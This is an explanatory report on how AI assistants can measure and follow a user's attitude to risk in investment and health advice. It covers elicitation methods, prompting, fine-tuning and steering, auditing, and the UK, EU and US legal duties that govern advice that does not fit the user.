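His account suggests that telling users may be enough when a developer corrects an assistant's forecast of share returns, since this improves the facts behind the advice. It also suggests that users should have a say if the developer changes how heavily the assistant weighs losses, because that changes whose values the advice reflects. In practice, a developer may struggle to make one change without the other, as Yamin and colleagues found when they corrected models' probabilities of disease.

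## How can an assistant be made to follow a person's attitude to risk?

A developer who wants advice to follow each user's attitude to risk has to measure the attitude, represent it in a form the assistant can use, apply it to the choice and check the result. The steps depend on each other, so the advice may not match the user's attitude if the model ignores the answers to a good questionnaire, or if it follows instructions perfectly but the measurement is bad.

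### Price lists

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a series of paired lotteries in which the riskier one gradually becomes more attractive. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a well-known list by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both have a 10% chance of the higher prize in the first row, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points with each later row. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth row.

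Suppose a person chooses the safer lottery six times and then switches. The last column gives the γ at which someone with the standard constant-γ utility function would find the two lotteries equally good.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average advantage of the riskier lottery | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | $0.18 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $0.51 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $0.85 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.18 | 0.97 |

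The person refused the riskier lottery in row 6 and took it in row 7, so their γ lies between 0.41 and 0.68, or roughly 0.55.

This number would be disastrous in a pension plan because, under the Merton rule and the earlier market assumptions, this mildly cautious person would borrow to hold shares worth 281% of their savings. As with the $10 gambles that researchers offered to models, the calculation ignores any other wealth.

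A question about larger sums gives a more useful answer. A German survey asked people how much of an imagined €100,000 prize they would invest in an asset equally likely to double or halve in two years. If the prize is a person's whole wealth and they invest a fraction f, then γ = ln 2 / ln[(1 + f)/(1 − f/2)]. Someone who invests €20,000 has a γ of 2.4, for which the Merton rule gives 64% in shares. But the survey only allowed multiples of €20,000, so a person whose ideal amount was anywhere from €10,000 to €30,000 might give the same answer. The rule gives 33% in shares for the lower amount and 95% for the higher.

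An assistant that relies on imaginary lotteries may also overestimate how much risk its users will accept. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when they would really receive the prizes. People also became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the prizes were real.

### Gambles with health

Health economists use two similar methods. In a time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with an illness. If the answer is eight, a year with the illness scores 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living with the illness and taking a treatment that either cures it or kills them at once. If they would accept up to a 20% chance of death, the score is again 0.8.

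Time trade-off and standard gamble scores can differ because only the standard gamble involves risk. Suppose two patients each think that 24 months with nausea are worth 21.6 good months, which is a time trade-off score of 0.9. One is neutral about risks to the length of her life and would accept a 10% chance of immediate death for a cure. The other has a γ of 0.5 and would accept only about a 5% chance, so his standard gamble score is about 0.95. An assistant that used only the time trade-off would measure how much each patient minds nausea, but not their willingness to risk death to avoid it.

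Health economists mostly average such scores over many people to judge which treatments are worth funding. The scores are less reliable for advising one patient, because both methods rely on hypothetical choices and few people have practice in weighing a 5% chance of death.

### Questionnaires and records

An assistant can also ask people how willing they are to take risks, or how often they do risky things. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability varies between areas of life as well as between kinds of measure:

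| Measure | Average reliability | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.52 (work) | 0.66 (recreation) |
| How often people take risks | 0.60 | 0.18 (ethics) | 0.91 (smoking) |
| Lotteries and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 (insurance) | 0.33 (investment) |

The price list belongs to the least reliable group of these methods, although it looks the most precise. Asking people directly about their general willingness to take risks works better. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey of 22,000 Germans in which people's answers predicted how they behaved in experiments with real money.

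A reliable measure of risk preference may still measure the wrong thing. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that two measures of the same trait should correlate at 0.5 or more. Measures of risk preference correlate much more weakly than that, so a developer should choose one close to the decision the assistant will support. For example, how often someone goes skydiving is a poor guide to how they would feel about losing a third of their pension.

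Records of real decisions don't rely on choices about imaginary money or on people's memories. An investment app, for example, could infer a client's attitude to risk from past trades. But Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a record may not show which alternatives the person considered. Someone who keeps all their savings in cash may dislike risk, or may never have considered shares. The researchers suggest combining records with direct questions, such as how satisfied the client was with a particular trade.

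### Letting the assistant ask

Conversation could make these measurements less tedious. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, a small model interviewed each participant in about five minutes, but it did little better than guessing for the risk-taking investor. It also kept no explicit record of how uncertain it was.

Bayesian methods record how likely each possible attitude to risk is and update those probabilities after every answer. Suppose a client's risk aversion, γ, is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8, and people answer against their own preference one time in five. The assistant offers a choice between a coin toss that leaves the client with either $50,000 or $100,000 in total and a sure $63,000. Only someone with γ = 2 should prefer the toss. If the client takes the sure money, the probabilities become 11%, 44% and 44%. The assistant then lowers the sure amount to $58,000,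 which only someone with γ = 8 should prefer to the toss. If the client takes the toss, the probabilities become 17%, 67% and 17%.

The average γ is 4.3, for which the Merton rule gives 36% in shares. That is slightly less than the 39% for a client whose γ is known to be 4, because a mistake harms a very cautious client more than a bold one.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to several preferences at once, including risk, fees and income. A language model conducts the conversation, while a separate program keeps 200 weighted guesses about what the client wants. The program picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about how the client would rank the portfolios. Its initial guesses come from patterns in a US survey of investors, and a developer can inspect and correct these patterns.

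The researchers tested the system on five simulated investors, with 50 conversations each and 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured how far each recommendation fell short of the investor's best portfolio. After one question the average shortfall was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% below both. Further questions sometimes made the advice worse. For the young risk-taker and the retiree, a simpler version that only asked clients to compare portfolios did better in the end.

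The test suited the system well. Unlike real clients, who contradict themselves and change their minds, each simulated investor had fixed preferences that combined in a simple weighted sum, which is also how the program represents preferences.

More questions also take up more of the client's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) describes a user with n yes-or-no preferences. The assistant asks about k of them and guesses the rest, getting B wrong, and the user's utility is n − k − B. A question is worth asking only if it prevents more than one wrong guess on average. Since a blind guess is wrong half the time, the answer must also help predict other preferences. The paper also tries other penalties, and for investment advice a question should count for far less than an error. Mistaking a γ of 4 for 2 costs someone with $100,000 about $960 a year, which would justify a minute of questions.

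### Stating the attitude in the prompt

Once a developer has measured a person's attitude to risk, the easiest way to use it is to describe it in the prompt. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test of risk tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 when told to be aggressive and 15.9 when told to be cautious. The prompts moved every model's score in the right direction but gave little control over how far it moved.

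Examples worked no better. When the researchers showed models up to 40 choices that followed a particular utility function, the models did not get better at predicting further choices. Newer models may learn more from examples. But in the hospital cases, only some newer models followed a stated cost ratio closely, and Basu's prompts that scored treatments against several criteria made no clear difference.

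### Doing the sums outside the model

A language model can also supply the ingredients of a decision and leave the final calculation to an ordinary program. *DeLLMa* (2024) does this in four steps:

1. The model lists the unknown facts that matter to the user's goal.
2. It estimates how likely each possible value is.
3. It builds a utility function that scores every action under every possibility.
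4. The method calculates each action's expected utility and picks the highest.

The model's default attitude to risk can return in step 3, because the model derives the utilities from the user's stated goal. A developer could instead use the person's own measured utilities. In the hospital example, the model would estimate a 20% chance of an emergency, and the program would compare that with the 17% threshold from the patient's 5:1 ratio. A doctor could see both numbers and correct either one if it was wrong.

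This separation is the method's main advantage, but a badly calibrated probability still leads to bad advice, as does a list of unknowns that leaves out an $80,000 bill. Tiwari and colleagues' system allows firm rules that exclude some portfolios, which could protect the money for the bill however much risk the client is willing to take.

The calculation also has to allow for mistaken answers. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026), a robo-adviser stores a client's choices between lotteries over many visits and keeps only the utility functions that fit them all. It then finds the best portfolio for one of these functions. The method assumes that clients never answer wrongly, but lottery choices are unreliable, and a single mistake could permanently rule out the function that best describes the client.

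### Training a model to have the attitude

Fine-tuning builds the attitude into the model. Wang and colleagues used a formula to simulate how a person with a given utility function would choose between lotteries, with some random error. They applied it to thousands of random lotteries and trained models to make the same choices. The better of their two training methods taught models to favour the chosen lottery over the rejected one. On new lotteries, these models matched 85% to 98% of the target choices. Because the target choices included random error, even the formula would have matched only 94% to nearly 100% of them.

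Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each towards a different level of risk aversion, and tested them on unseen portfolios. One version was 13% below its target and the other about 1% above. Both gaps exceed the reported margins of error but are small for practical purposes. Training also made the model less sensitive to the order of the options.

When Wang and colleagues gave their models a questionnaire about several areas of life, the models' willingness to take financial risks had changed much more than their willingness to take health, ethical or social risks. A firm that trains an assistant to be cautious about lotteries therefore cannot assume it will be equally cautious about health questions such as chest pain.

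The most risk-seeking version also rated risky activities as less dangerous, so training meant to change how the model weighed outcomes had also changed its estimates of the risks. A bold client wants an adviser to accept more risk on the client's behalf without underestimating it.

### Steering the model's internal activity

Developers can also change a model's behaviour while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations. If h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and c for its strength, the new activations are h + cv.

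In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for a vector that controls risk-taking in Gemma-2-9B. They had the model choose between two gambles, each with its own chances of winning $0, $50 or $100. After each choice, they paired the chosen gamble with a new random one, and the gambles the model kept over 3,000 rounds showed which kinds it favoured. They then recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was, and fitted a regression that predicted its preferences from only the most useful activations. The regression's coefficients became the steering vector.

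They tested the vector on four standard choices, such as one between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Adding it made the model choose the riskier option more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A simpler vector, made by comparing words such as "danger" and "safety", had little effect on these choices.

The vector also affected tasks unrelated to gambles. It changed the model's risk ratings for 150 activities, from bungee jumping to betting on horses. When the researchers steered the model towards risk-taking, it described stealing a cable television connection as a relatively minor offence. This is a serious drawback for giving advice, because an assistant steered to suit a bold investor might understate the risk of shares or the seriousness of tax fraud.

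Other attempts at steering have had mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) made a Qwen3 model more cautious by steering it towards fear, both through prompts and through its activations. But in *Representation Without Control* (2026), steering a Gemma model in either of two opposite directions raised its average bet slightly and left its typical bet unchanged. That experiment used a vector for whether a gain or loss was final or only on paper, so it doesn't directly contradict Zhu and colleagues, but it shows that a pattern in a model's activations may offer no control over its choices.

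Steering also requires access to a model's internal workings. The developer of a closed model could use steering, but a bank that only pays for access to the model usually could not.

### How often to ask again

Even a perfect measurement of a person's attitude to risk goes out of date. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) studies a robo-adviser that manages a client's money and asks about risk at regular intervals. The client's true risk aversion changes with age, the economy and personal events. Between conversations, the adviser can allow for age and the economy, but it learns about personal events only by asking.

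Asking often has a cost because recent returns colour the client's answers. If φ is the number of months between conversations, the client reports:

reported γ = true γ × exp(−β × average surprise return over the last φ months)

Here β measures how strongly the client reacts to the market. The client sounds too bold after a good month and too cautious after a bad one. Over longer periods, good and bad months partly cancel out, so the answer is less distorted. But the longer the adviser waits, the more likely it is to miss a change in the client's life.

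The researchers' approximate formula shows how these errors balance. With values from their examples (β = 4, market volatility of 20% a year and a 5% chance each month of a personal change), an adviser that asks every month misjudges the client's risk tolerance by about 18% on average. Asking every four months reduces the error to 12%, the lowest possible, while asking once a year raises it back to 18%. For a client who reacts twice as strongly to the market, the best interval is about seven months.

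Some firms already discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. Capponi and colleagues quote the robo-adviser Wealthfront, which allowed one change a month and suggested that clients who attempted more than three a year try another manager.

Their adviser uses only the latest answer and assumes the market is the only source of error. People's answers also vary at random, but an adviser that kept earlier answers could average out some of that noise. It could also ask whether an unexpected change was deliberate, which worked well in Bakshi and colleagues' scripted test. A modern assistant may therefore be able to ask more often than the formula suggests without overreacting.

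### Auditing the result

Few of these methods have faced real users:

| Approach | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Price lists and questionnaires | Real people, in many studies |
| Interviews by a language model | 60 people playing assigned investors |
| Interviews combined with a Bayesian program | Five simulated investors |
| Prompting, fine-tuning and steering towards a chosen attitude | Lotteries, questionnaires and short descriptions |
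| Asking again at intervals | A mathematical model |

A firm therefore has to test its own product. A basic audit starts with one client and changes one detail at a time. Suppose the client has a γ of 4, savings of $100,000 and no wages, and the prompt includes the market assumptions used above. An audit might find the following:

| Case | Right share of savings in shares | Assistant's recommendation |
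|---|---|---|
| Original client | 39% | 39% |
| Same prompt again | 39% | 40% |
| Client has γ = 8 | 19% | 20% |
| Client has γ = 2 | 77% | 54% |
| $80,000 bill due next year | 8% | 38% |
| Options in reverse order | 39% | 46% |

The repeated prompt shows that chance accounts for only about a point. The assistant serves the cautious client well but recommends too little in shares to the bold one, which costs that client about $170 a year. The fault must lie in how the assistant handles boldness, because a gloomy forecast for shares would have lowered the recommendation for all the clients. The assistant also ignores the bill, so it fails to consider risk capacity, and it reacts to the order of the options, which should not matter.

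Changing one detail at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of details. Bakshi and colleagues found that changing an answer about risk changed the advice much more for young clients than for old ones, which an audit of only 40-year-olds would not have shown. Their use of two real answers from the same person is also worth copying, because invented clients are usually too consistent.

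An audit should also cover whole conversations. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) uses simulated users who have a hidden table of utilities but talk as people do, some vaguely and others precisely. One might say "I'm worried about what this means for our after-school programs" instead of giving a number. The final decision is then scored using the table. Tests with simulated users are cheap enough to rerun after every update, but in the Oxford health study simulated users barely predicted how real people fared.

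Tests with real people have a different difficulty, because a person's true γ is unknown. An auditor can at least show each participant the recommended portfolio beside a safer and a riskier one, with the likely gains and worst losses in dollars, and ask which they would choose. If most people choose the safer one, or most choose the riskier one, the assistant's default is probably wrong for them. If equal numbers choose the safer and the riskier ones, the default may be about right on average, but the assistant is failing to distinguish between its users.

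## Who is answerable in law when the advice does not fit?

If an audit finds that a firm's assistant puts cautious clients into risky portfolios, the law determines whether the firm has to correct this and whether the clients can recover their losses. Most of the relevant rules are older than language models and apply to financial advisers, doctors and manufacturers. Whether they also cover an assistant depends mainly on who offers it and for what purpose.

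### The duty to recommend what suits the client

EU financial law comes close to requiring advisers to match their advice to the client's attitude to risk, as a good adviser aims to do. Under the MiFID II directive, a firm that gives investment advice must ask about the client's knowledge, finances and objectives. Its recommendation must suit both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses. An adviser who put $77,000 in shares for the bold investor with the $80,000 bill would breach the requirement on ability to bear losses, however keen the investor was.

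The detailed EU rules also require firms to check that their questionnaires on risk tolerance are fit for purpose and to look for obvious inaccuracies in clients' answers. Guidelines from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, suggest asking how large a loss a client would accept over a given period, rather than whether they feel comfortable with risk. A firm remains fully responsible for suitability when it advises through an automated system, including a language model.

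In the United States, brokers and investment advisers have separate duties. Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, considering factors such as risk tolerance, time horizon and need for cash. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty under a 1940 law. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suggested that robo-advisers alert clients whose answers contradict one another. Such an alert is similar to the clarifying question that worked in Bakshi and colleagues' scripted test.

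The EU and US rules all require advice to fit the client, but only roughly. An adviser needs a reasonable basis for a recommendation but does not have to find the best portfolio. Regulators may also find it easier to prove that a firm misled its clients than that its advice didn't suit them. In 2022, Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle an SEC case about its robo-adviser, which kept part of clients' money in cash. Schwab had told clients that a disciplined investment method determined the amount, but according to the SEC, it had set the amount to earn a certain income for itself. The SEC based its case on those statements, not on how much cash each client should have held.

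It is unclear whether the 1940 law covers a general-purpose chatbot. The law applies to anyone whose business includes advising others about securities for pay. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court exempted newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. A chatbot that asks about a user's income and fears is less like a newsletter, but its developer could argue that subscribers pay for a general tool, not investment advice.

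### The British boundary

Britain kept suitability rules much like the EU's after Brexit. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance commissioned by the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), explains the limits of those rules. Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and a firm needs FCA authorisation to give it. Guidance provides information or narrows the options. Since April 2026, firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", which suggests products to groups of people with similar characteristics.

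According to the FCA's March 2026 report on the limits of its remit, people who ask ChatGPT or Claude about money are not receiving regulated advice. A model deployed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the rules. The same recommendation can therefore have a different legal status depending on its source:

| Source of the recommendation | Whom it has to suit | Can the user go to the Financial Ombudsman? |
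|---|---|---|
| Authorised adviser, with or without AI | The individual client | Yes |
| Firm offering targeted support | A group of similar people | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot | Nobody in particular | No |

Under targeted support, a firm checks only whether a suggestion fits the group. Suppose it suggests holding 39% in shares to a group that includes investors with γ = 2, 4 and 8. By the earlier formula, the suggestion is right for the investor with γ = 4 and costs each of the other two 0.48% a year. The firm could reduce these losses by grouping people by attitude to risk as well as by age or savings.

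Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's reading of the law on general-purpose chatbots "deserves serious scrutiny". British law helps his case because it applies an older, wider test to unauthorised businesses. An authorised firm gives regulated investment advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, but the test for unauthorised businesses covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal.

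However, developers benefit from the word "particular". A chatbot that recommends a named fund might meet the test, but one that recommends putting 77% in shares without naming a product probably would not. Much of the harm from mismatched advice comes from that split between shares and safe assets. A human who gave only such general advice would usually fall outside the rules too.

### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

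Mills concludes that the British framework is sound and works well while AI helps people decide. He expects more difficulty as assistants begin to act within limits their users set in advance. Consent given once may not cover thousands of small decisions, and users may lose money before they notice anything wrong.

In his first recommendation, Mills asked the FCA to examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm results. That timetable would end in early January 2027. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory boundary, or leave it unchanged. Mills also describes a middle option, in which the Treasury brings a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation.

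Two of his concerns are directly relevant to whether advice fits the user. Regulated firms, which must make sure their advice is suitable, told the review that they can't offer help as personal as an unregulated chatbot's. Chatbot developers might also start taking referral fees or payments for featuring products. If an assistant then recommended a risky fund, the user would not know whether the recommendation came from a wrong estimate of their attitude to risk or from a sponsor's payment.

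Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded in a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). Rusu announced that the regulator was taking up six of the seven recommendations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It will not build the public AI service for financial guidance that Mills proposed. On chatbots, COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* quotes Rusu as saying that the answer is "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer".

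For now, the FCA is asking AI companies for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA set no deadline for them. Disclaimers could correct the widespread belief that chatbot advice is regulated, but they don't make the advice fit the investor any better. An investor with γ = 4 who reads the disclaimer and still follows advice to hold 77% in shares loses as much as one who never read it.

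The FCA also published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice for regulated firms. They add no new rules, but National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that good firms test outcomes "across different consumer characteristics and scenarios". Such tests could reveal a mismatch if firms included attitude to risk among the characteristics. In Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk calls for firms to have "auditable suitability logic", which would let an outsider trace how facts about the client led to the recommendation.

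The boundary may still change. Six days before Rusu's speech, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that a change might eventually be needed, but that this was a question for society and Parliament, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). MLex's *UK govt accepts call for regulators to clarify AI rules* (2026) reports that in July the government had accepted a call to review the boundary for AI-generated guidance.

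### Knowledge without a fiduciary duty

Andrew Lo, the MIT economist who worked with Ross to test OpenAI's models on synthetic clients, has pointed out that models have financial knowledge but no fiduciary duty. Improving the models will not by itself create that duty. A human adviser who recommends a fund because it pays commission can lose their licence or be sued, but a general-purpose chatbot has no licence, and its developer has not agreed to put the user's interests first.

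The law could hold every assistant to the standard of a human adviser. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), an article by the Gibraltar law firm Hassans, argues that this would be unworkable and would probably lead chatbots to refuse questions about money. The people who rely most on chatbots are those who could never pay for advice.

Refusal could cost these people a lot of money. In the earlier comparison of free and paid advice, a bold investor who would otherwise own no shares gained 1.18% a year from a free assistant that was much too cautious for them. The argument against refusal is weaker for someone who needs the money soon. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives regulated debt advice, reports in its response, *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, that chatbots' financial advice lacks nuance.

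The law could impose one part of a fiduciary duty, loyalty, without the other, a suitability test. A suitability test requires an assistant to learn a lot about each user, and a developer might prefer to block the question. A duty of loyalty would only stop the developer from biasing answers to increase its own profits or a sponsor's, so the developer would have much less reason to block questions. Britain's regulators have moved a little in this direction. In October 2026, the FCA and three others issued a joint statement on AI agents that act for their users. The Legal 500 reports that companies should consider how to disclose commercial interests that influence recommendations.

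### What a patient would want to know

British medical law gives a patient's values a direct role. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Her obstetrician did not mention a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The doctor thought that serious harm was very unlikely and that women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities.

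In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material. For example, a 1% risk of a weaker voice might be material for a singer but not for somebody else.

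The ruling concerns what doctors must disclose, which depends on what the patient cares about. A doctor who tells the singer about the risk to her voice has met this duty even if the recommendation that follows suits her badly, because she can refuse. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the Supreme Court held that doctors don't have to mention a treatment they consider inappropriate if a responsible body of medical opinion would agree. Patients therefore have a strong legal claim to know the risks of the options a doctor offers, but less say over which options are offered. Some American states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what doctors usually tell patients.

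A doctor who uses an assistant still owes these duties. If the assistant's summary leaves out a side effect that the patient has said they fear, the doctor may be liable for not mentioning it. The rule is harder to apply when someone asks a chatbot at home, because no doctor is seeking their consent to treatment.

### When health software counts as a medical device

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, not a patient, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to check the basis of each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. Software for emergencies generally fails this condition, because doctors may not have time to check.

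Until January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. It then relaxed its guidance, which now says the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For the cancer patient choosing between longer life and fewer side effects, both options are appropriate, so the software should still present both. This leaves room for the patient's values, but the guidance includes no check on whether anybody asks about them.

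Software for patients does not qualify for this exemption. Whether it is a device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, which regulators judge partly from the maker's claims. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

When the FDA does review a device, it assesses whether the device is safe and effective for its intended use. It can consider surveys of patients' preferences, but these describe patients as a group. The FDA might approve a triage device with a threshold of 10%, which would suit patients who consider a missed emergency nine times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit. Patients who are less worried about a missed emergency would be sent to hospital sooner than they would like.

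How EU medical-device law treats software also depends on the maker's stated purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs at least moderate scrutiny, and more if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act adds duties for most AI in such devices, including risk management, accuracy, human oversight and clear instructions. These were due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. None of these duties requires a recommendation to match a patient's priorities. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not investment advice, which remains mainly under MiFID II.

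### Oversight that loosens in stages

Hassans asks whether regulators could permit an AI system to handle defined products or customers and widen that permission as evidence builds. Utah is trying something similar in medicine. In October 2026, it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reports. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

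If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A limit of 0.6% may be low enough for advice on acne creams, but it would be far too high for a system that decides who goes to hospital.

These stages depend on how many patients the AI has treated, not on how well its prescriptions match what patients want. One patient may accept weeks of sore skin for a faster result, while another may prefer a milder cream. A regulator could add a test of fit by showing some patients the reasonable alternatives and recording how often they would have preferred one to the AI's prescription. The AI would have to pass both tests before oversight loosened.

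### Disclaimers, complaints and compensation

A British investor who gets unsuitable advice from an authorised firm can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. Someone who followed a general-purpose chatbot's advice probably cannot use this route, according to the Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*. They would have to use consumer law or sue.

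Courts have treated disclaimers differently depending on who runs the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known which page to trust. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a libel claim over a false statement by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. Neither case concerned advice about risk, but they suggest that a bank would find it harder to avoid liability for its own assistant than OpenAI would for a general one.

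Product liability is another route, but courts have been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a reader who was hurt, because the advice was not part of the newspaper as a physical product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a US federal judge allowed product liability claims about a chatbot app's design, rather than the ideas it expressed, to proceed. The companies later settled.

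This distinction could matter for mismatched advice. A single false statement about a fund resembles the newspaper's mistake, whereas a default that treats a missed emergency as no worse than a needless trip affects every user and looks more like a design fault. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly includes software and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. But it compensates injury and property damage, not purely financial losses, so it might help a patient whom an assistant wrongly told to stay at home but not an investor with the wrong portfolio.

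Most of these routes also require an actual loss. Suppose the investor with γ = 4 and $100,000 follows advice to hold 77% in shares instead of 39%. If shares fall by 20%, the investor loses $15,400 instead of $7,800 and could claim the $7,600 difference from an authorised adviser. If shares rise by 20%, the investor has nothing to claim, although the advice was just as unsuitable. If an assistant wrongly tells patients with a 20% chance of an emergency to stay at home, four out of five will come to no harm and have no case. A regulator can fine an authorised firm for unsuitable advice before anyone loses money, but no regulator currently checks whether a general-purpose chatbot's advice fits the user.
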